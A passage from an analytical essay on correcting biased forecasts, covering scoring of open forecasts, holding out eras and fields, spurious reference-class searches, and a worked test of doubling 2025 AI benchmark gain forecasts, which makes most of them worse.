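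Open forecasts also make the rule harder to score. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) describes a naive solution called the hinge error, which counts an open case only if its forecast date has already passed. But in an audit after 20 years, a 20-year forecast can never do worse than a 40-year one, so the score favours earlier dates. Taggart and colleagues show that you can score medians fairly if you treat forecasts and outcomes alike, which here means capping both the forecast wait and the actual wait at 20 years and taking the difference.

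| Average error in years | Raw forecasts | Halved forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the six events that happened | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| All ten, with the hinge error | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| All ten, with both waits capped at 20 years | 6.5 | 7.6 |

Halving wins easily on the first score but loses on the last. There is also a proof that no comparable score exists for the average wait, which is a good reason to ask a source for its median instead.

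Neither estimate is reliable if long forecasts have a different bias from short ones, since the record has little evidence about G and H beyond the first 20 years. The failure time model also assumes that every event happens eventually. If J is impossible, you need a separate estimate of the chance that an event never happens.

### Why early audits find only one kind of error

An audit done before a forecast's date can show that the forecast was too late, but not that it was right or too early. If you had audited the same ten forecasts at the end of 2016, you would have found four events, A to D, with ratios from 0.2 to 0.5. Ignoring the other six would have led you to divide every wait by three. The Kaplan-Meier method would have stopped with 55% of the forecasts still open, so ten years would have been too short to give a median.

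Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each one. Until the last deadline had passed, this perfect forecaster still appeared to give probabilities that were too low. He then looked at 2,018 settled questions on Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines still in the future, but including them raised the share of events that happened by 1.47 percentage points for the same forecasts. (Metaculus allows for this in its public track record.)

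Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every forecast whose deadline hasn't passed, even if you know the outcome. In the invented set this removes B as well as G and H, and the median ratio of the other seven is again 1.

The filter discards a lot of information about long forecasts. Lehmann would prefer forecasters to give a probability for each year, because then you can score the years that have passed. The LEAP experts' answers on the Millennium problems imply about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. You can score that figure now, whereas you can calculate the ratio for their 2038 median only because the event came early.

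### Holding out whole fields and eras

The usual way to test a correction on a small record is to leave out one forecast, estimate the correction from the others, test it on the one left out, and repeat for each forecast. This method fails badly when the same unexpected event affected many of the forecasts. The correction is then estimated from forecasts with the same error as the one left out, so it seems to help even if the source has no lasting bias, but it makes forecasts worse in a new era.

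So a correction has to be derived without any data from the era it is tested on. The same goes for fields, because a rule derived from solar costs and tested on other solar costs may hold only for solar. For AI, 2024 is a natural place to divide the record, because Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration in several measures around the arrival of reasoning models that year. A correction estimated from earlier forecasts should be tested on later ones, and the reverse test is also worth running.

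Holding out eras leaves very few tests. A record with three eras gives three results, however many forecasts it contains. Three results can clearly show that a rule fails, but they are hardly enough to clearly show that it works.

When you have a long series from one source, you can roll forward through time instead. At each date, you estimate the correction from the outcomes known by then and apply it to the next forecast. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) tests several corrections this way and reports that the Mincer-Zarnowitz line consistently failed to improve the forecasts. With technology dates, the outcomes known at each step are mostly the early ones, so you have to repeat the censored estimate every time.

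The corrected forecast also has to beat one that extends the current trend. In the 2022 tournament, even the group medians didn't do that, so a correction that improved them a little might still have been a waste of effort. The test requires choosing the trend's starting year in advance, because for AI, whether you use the trend from before 2024 or the one after it can matter more than the correction.

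### How a search produces a winner

Suppose a source has no bias in any field, and its log errors have a standard deviation of 1. You sort its record into ten reference classes with eight independent forecasts in each, and look for the class that most needs correcting. The average error in each class varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.35. The average furthest from zero will typically be about 0.65 below or above it, which is a factor of 0.52 or 1.9. You would conclude that forecasts in that class need to be roughly halved or doubled, even though the source has no bias.

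The rule cuts the mean squared error by about a third on the eight forecasts that suggested it, but raises the error by about 42% on new forecasts in the same class.

One defence is to require stronger evidence when you have tried more groupings. For a single class chosen in advance, an average beyond 0.69 in either direction, equivalent to a factor below 0.5 or above 2, is significant at the usual 5% level. For the most extreme of ten classes, the factor must be below 0.37 or above 2.7 to meet the same standard. The count must include every grouping you tried, even those you abandoned, and few people remember them all.

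Analysts often search for a result by choosing which questions to include. A critic described Metaculus's yes-or-no forecasts about AI as "near chance". Metaculus replied that the critic could reach this verdict only by using a small subset of its questions or making a doubtful assumption, and that its forecasts robustly beat simple baselines when it analysed all the questions.

### Doubling the forecast gains for 2025

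The 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey allow a small test on real forecasts. Suppose someone saw how far the tournament's forecasters had underestimated AI and adopted the rule "progress is twice as fast as forecast". They would then double each gain forecast in the AI Digest survey. On Cybench, for example, the score stood at 35% and the median forecast was 62%, a gain of 27 points. Doubling the gain to 54 points raises the forecast to 89%. The actual gain was 47 points, so the correction changes the log error from 0.55 (ln(47/27)) to −0.14 (ln(47/54)).

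The table does the same for all five benchmarks, using Epoch AI's figures and the scores after OpenAI announced o3. A positive error means the forecast gain was too small.

| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Forecast with gain doubled | Result | Log error, raw | Log error, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.59 | 1.13 | 0.06 | −0.63 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 104.3% | 80.9% | −0.57 | −1.27 |
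| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 89% | 82% | 0.55 | −0.14 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 95.5% | 72.6% | 0.30 | −0.39 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 56% | 40.7% | 0.04 | −0.65 |
| Average, ignoring sign | | | | | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The rule doubles the average error, makes four out of five forecasts worse and gives a SWE-bench score above 100%. Doubling the gain in log-odds instead keeps the percentages below 100 and puts SWE-bench at 95.5%, but the average error still rises from 0.36 to 0.62.

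The rule improves the revenue forecast, raising it from $16 billion to $27.3 billion against an actual $30.4 billion and reducing the log error from 0.82 to 0.13. But it still raises the average error across all six cases, including revenue, from 0.39 to 0.53.

Some of the starting scores are doubtful. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, explain that o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench didn't count under the survey's rules because o3 had five attempts at each problem. They later learned that a government test had already put the best Cybench score at 45%. Starting SWE-bench from 62%, the level reached in December 2024 without o3, and Cybench from 45% barely changes the result, giving an average error of 0.30 for the raw forecasts and 0.55 for the doubled ones.

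The two groups of forecasters were very different, though. The AI Digest's respondents expected unusually fast progress, and some had seen o3's results. The test therefore shows that the rule doesn't carry over from one group to the other, but doubling might still have worked on forecasts for 2025 by the tournament's own superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in Steinhardt's contest machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters went on underestimating progress. A correction might have stayed useful for the superforecasters after it had become harmful for the researchers.

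Five benchmarks from one year are also weak evidence, for the same reason that the tournament's four AI results were.

### When to drop the rule

A rule should lapse if its source changes its method or its members, or if whoever measures the thing it forecasts redefines it. Otherwise you need a trigger based on results. If you plan to drop the rule when the raw forecast beats the corrected one in at least eight of the next ten independent cases, you have about a 5% chance of dropping a rule that makes no difference. But a harmful rule that makes the forecast worse in 70% of cases has about a 62% chance of surviving the test.

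Fading the rule out gradually avoids relying on one weak test. Economists have long adjusted models by their recent errors. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) points out that this removes bias after a lasting shift but adds noise if nothing has shifted. Its method blends the adjusted and unadjusted forecasts, giving more weight to whichever has done better. Someone who started 2025 with equal weights on the raw and doubled gains would have multiplied the forecast gains by about 1.4. If each weight is inversely proportional to that forecast's average error, the benchmark results reduce the multiplier to about 1.26 for 2026.

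Another option is to correct only when the recent bias is too large to be noise. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026) makes no correction while the estimated bias is within a "dead zone" around zero. This method improved the score of forecast ranges by up to 32% for models with a persistent bias and left the ranges unchanged for models that quickly correct themselves. A survey whose respondents revise their views after every surprise is more like the self-correcting models.

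How quickly a correction should respond to recent errors depends on how long errors last. If errors average zero and each has a correlation of ρ with the next, subtracting the whole of the last error changes the expected squared error from σ² to 2(1 − ρ)σ², which is an improvement only if ρ is above 0.5. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) finds in simulations of 120 monthly forecasts that correcting a combined forecast improves accuracy when the underlying errors are persistent enough. Yearly projections that repeat the same assumption may have errors this persistent, but a handful of AI surveys is too few to tell whether ρ is 0.3 or 0.7.

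### Alternatives to a fixed factor

If a source's errors are large but some are too early and others too late, widening the range is better than moving the median. The 2026 machine forecast had a median of 2040, with a 10% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2076, which fits a log scatter of about 1. If the source's past errors had a scatter of 1.27, as in the ten invented forecasts, the 10% and 90% dates would move to late 2028 and 2097, and the median would stay at 2040.

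Forecasters are also less tempted to overdo widening. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's original range for METR's time horizon was 15 to 40 hours (20th to 80th percentile). That range contains METR's November figure, which her later correction seems to have overshot. But widening doesn't always help. The AI Digest's ranges for benchmarks were already about right, and widening them would only have made them vaguer.

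Correcting by field helps if the fields differ, but each factor is then estimated from fewer cases. With a scatter of 1 and four independent cases, an estimated factor of 0.5 for one field shrinks to about 0.71. Forecasts within a field should also tend to err in the same direction. RE-Bench, SWE-bench and Cybench all involve a lot of coding, but the geometric mean of their ratios of actual to forecast gain is 1.01, so a correction for "coding" would have changed almost nothing and left two large errors in place.

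Repairing the model that produced the error takes more work and requires a diagnosis. Todd found two faults in his own forecasts from early 2025. He had placed many of them halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024. He had also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as equal to one from 2% to 4%, although on a log scale the equivalent rise is from 10% to 20%. He says that he had fixed both faults by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, but that is his own judgement of a few forecasts. After the repair, his forecasts could still be too high or too low. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high, and a standing rule to raise all his numbers would have made it higher still.

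The AI Futures Project has rescaled its scenario and rebuilt its model. The old model relied on METR's time horizon, and nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds an estimate based on how much AI speeds programmers up. In its simplest version, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. One author puts the current speed-up at 2, the level needed at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The speed-up minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which the group derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the same growth would take 15 months. A critic can dispute any of these inputs more easily than a factor of 0.75.

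A repaired model can still have faults that nobody has found. One author got almost the same date from all three of the group's methods, but the group concedes in a note in the update that its members may have chosen their inputs to confirm what they already thought. Lifland has again set his own date later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes, though by less than last time because the new model is better tested.
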